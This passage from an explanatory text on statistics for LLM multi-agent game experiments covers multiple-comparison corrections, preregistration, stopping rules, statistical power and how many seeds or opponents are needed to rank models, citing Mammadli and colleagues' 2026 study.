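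The comparison between talking and private writing would fail such a test under most reasonable limits. Its 95 per cent intervals ran from −0.03 to 0.48 and from −0.10 to 0.51. The 90 per cent intervals would be slightly narrower but would still reach about 0.45, half the total effect of talking. Social contact could therefore account for anywhere from none to about half of the drift.

### Many comparisons and early decisions

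An experimenter who compares two sets of rules in 20 combinations of model and prompt has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level, if the comparisons are independent and the rules have no effect. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Huynh and colleagues made 35 comparisons between prompts, so their threshold was about 0.0014. Every shift they highlighted had a p-value below 0.001.

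A Bonferroni correction can make it impossible for an experiment with few runs to reach significance. With 20 comparisons, the threshold is 0.0025. The smallest p-value an exact test can give with five runs per condition is about 0.008, even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other, so each condition needs at least six runs. Holm's method is somewhat less strict because it relaxes the threshold after each comparison that passes. In an exploratory study, the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant.

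These corrections cover only the comparisons that the experimenter reports. Zheng and colleagues also measured conformity and the consistency of the agents' wording, and talking affected each of these in only one scenario. They named the questionnaire as the main outcome in the paper but did not publicly register that choice beforehand. Both p-values stay below 0.05 when multiplied by three for the three outcomes, so the choice alone can't explain their result, though a weaker result might not have passed this test.

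Preregistration means publishing these choices before the experiment. For repeated games, the plan should specify the end states, the number of runs, the main comparisons, the smallest effect that matters and which runs to exclude. Chen automatically excluded runs with errors from the model provider or with unusually many moves that defaulted to passing. That is sensible, but passing can also be a sign of indecision, so experimenters should set the cut-off before seeing which runs it removes.

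The plan should also fix when to stop collecting data. If rules have no effect, an experimenter who tests the data after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14 per cent chance of reporting a false effect.

### How many runs are enough

Power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. If cooperation truly occurs in 80 per cent of runs with punishment and 30 per cent without it, Fisher's test detects the difference in only 43 per cent of experiments with ten runs per condition. With twenty runs per condition, it detects the difference in about 80 per cent. Detecting a smaller difference would require many more runs.

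Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, worked out how many repetitions they needed to rank ten open models in five two-player games. Each game lasted one round, and every pair of models played it in 300 independent repetitions (seeds).

They first calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the largest gap between two models' average scores by the typical spread of one model's scores across seeds. They expressed both as fractions of the average score. In the stag hunt, where players gain if they both take a risky option, the gap was 0.315 and the spread 0.559, giving a ratio of 0.56. The ratio was almost twice as high in a market game as in any other. It was lowest in Colonel Blotto, a contest over several battlefields, because all the models played it nearly the same way.

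Their second measure, decision accuracy, is the share of model pairs that a smaller set of seeds ranks in the same order as the full 300. It reached 95 per cent with 20 seeds in the market game, but only with 200 in Colonel Blotto. This measure overstates the reliability of large samples because the smaller set is drawn from the same 300 seeds. Even for two identical models, 200 of the 300 seeds would give the same order as the full set about 80 per cent of the time.

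The third measure is more useful. It gives the smallest true gap between models A and B that an experiment would detect with 80 per cent power at the 0.05 level:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / M]

Here M is the number of opponents that both models face, K is the number of seeds per opponent, and σ_A and σ_B are the spreads of each model's scores across seeds. ω measures how much the gap between the two models changes from one opponent to another. Suppose ω is 10 points and both spreads are 30.

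| Seeds per opponent | Detectable gap, 8 opponents | Detectable gap, 32 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.6 | 8.3 |
| 150 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| 300 | 10.2 | 5.1 |

Extra seeds reduce only the random variation against each opponent. Beyond about 150 seeds, most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight opponents, so adding opponents helps much more than adding seeds. This explains why Mammadli and colleagues found that the share of detectable gaps levelled off at around 150 seeds, and why some gaps remained undetectable even with 300.

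The number 150 doesn't apply to repeated games. Mammadli and colleagues state that their analysis does not directly apply when choices evolve over the rounds. They also tested programs that learned which model to use against an opponent, but to limit the cost they ran each program for 300 rounds with a single seed per opponent. These tests therefore have the same problem as the single runs in *Emergence World*.

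A complete run of a repeated game is the equivalent of a seed. The experimenter can do perhaps ten pilot runs per condition, measure how much they differ, and simulate the planned experiment with different numbers of runs. Pilot estimates are uncertain, so it is safer to assume somewhat more variation than the pilot showed.

Forty runs, 20 per condition, are then enough to detect a very large effect of one rule in one model. Spreading them over five models leaves four runs per condition for each model, too few to say much about any one of them. The experimenter can still test the average effect across the five models by reshuffling the condition labels within each model and combining the results.
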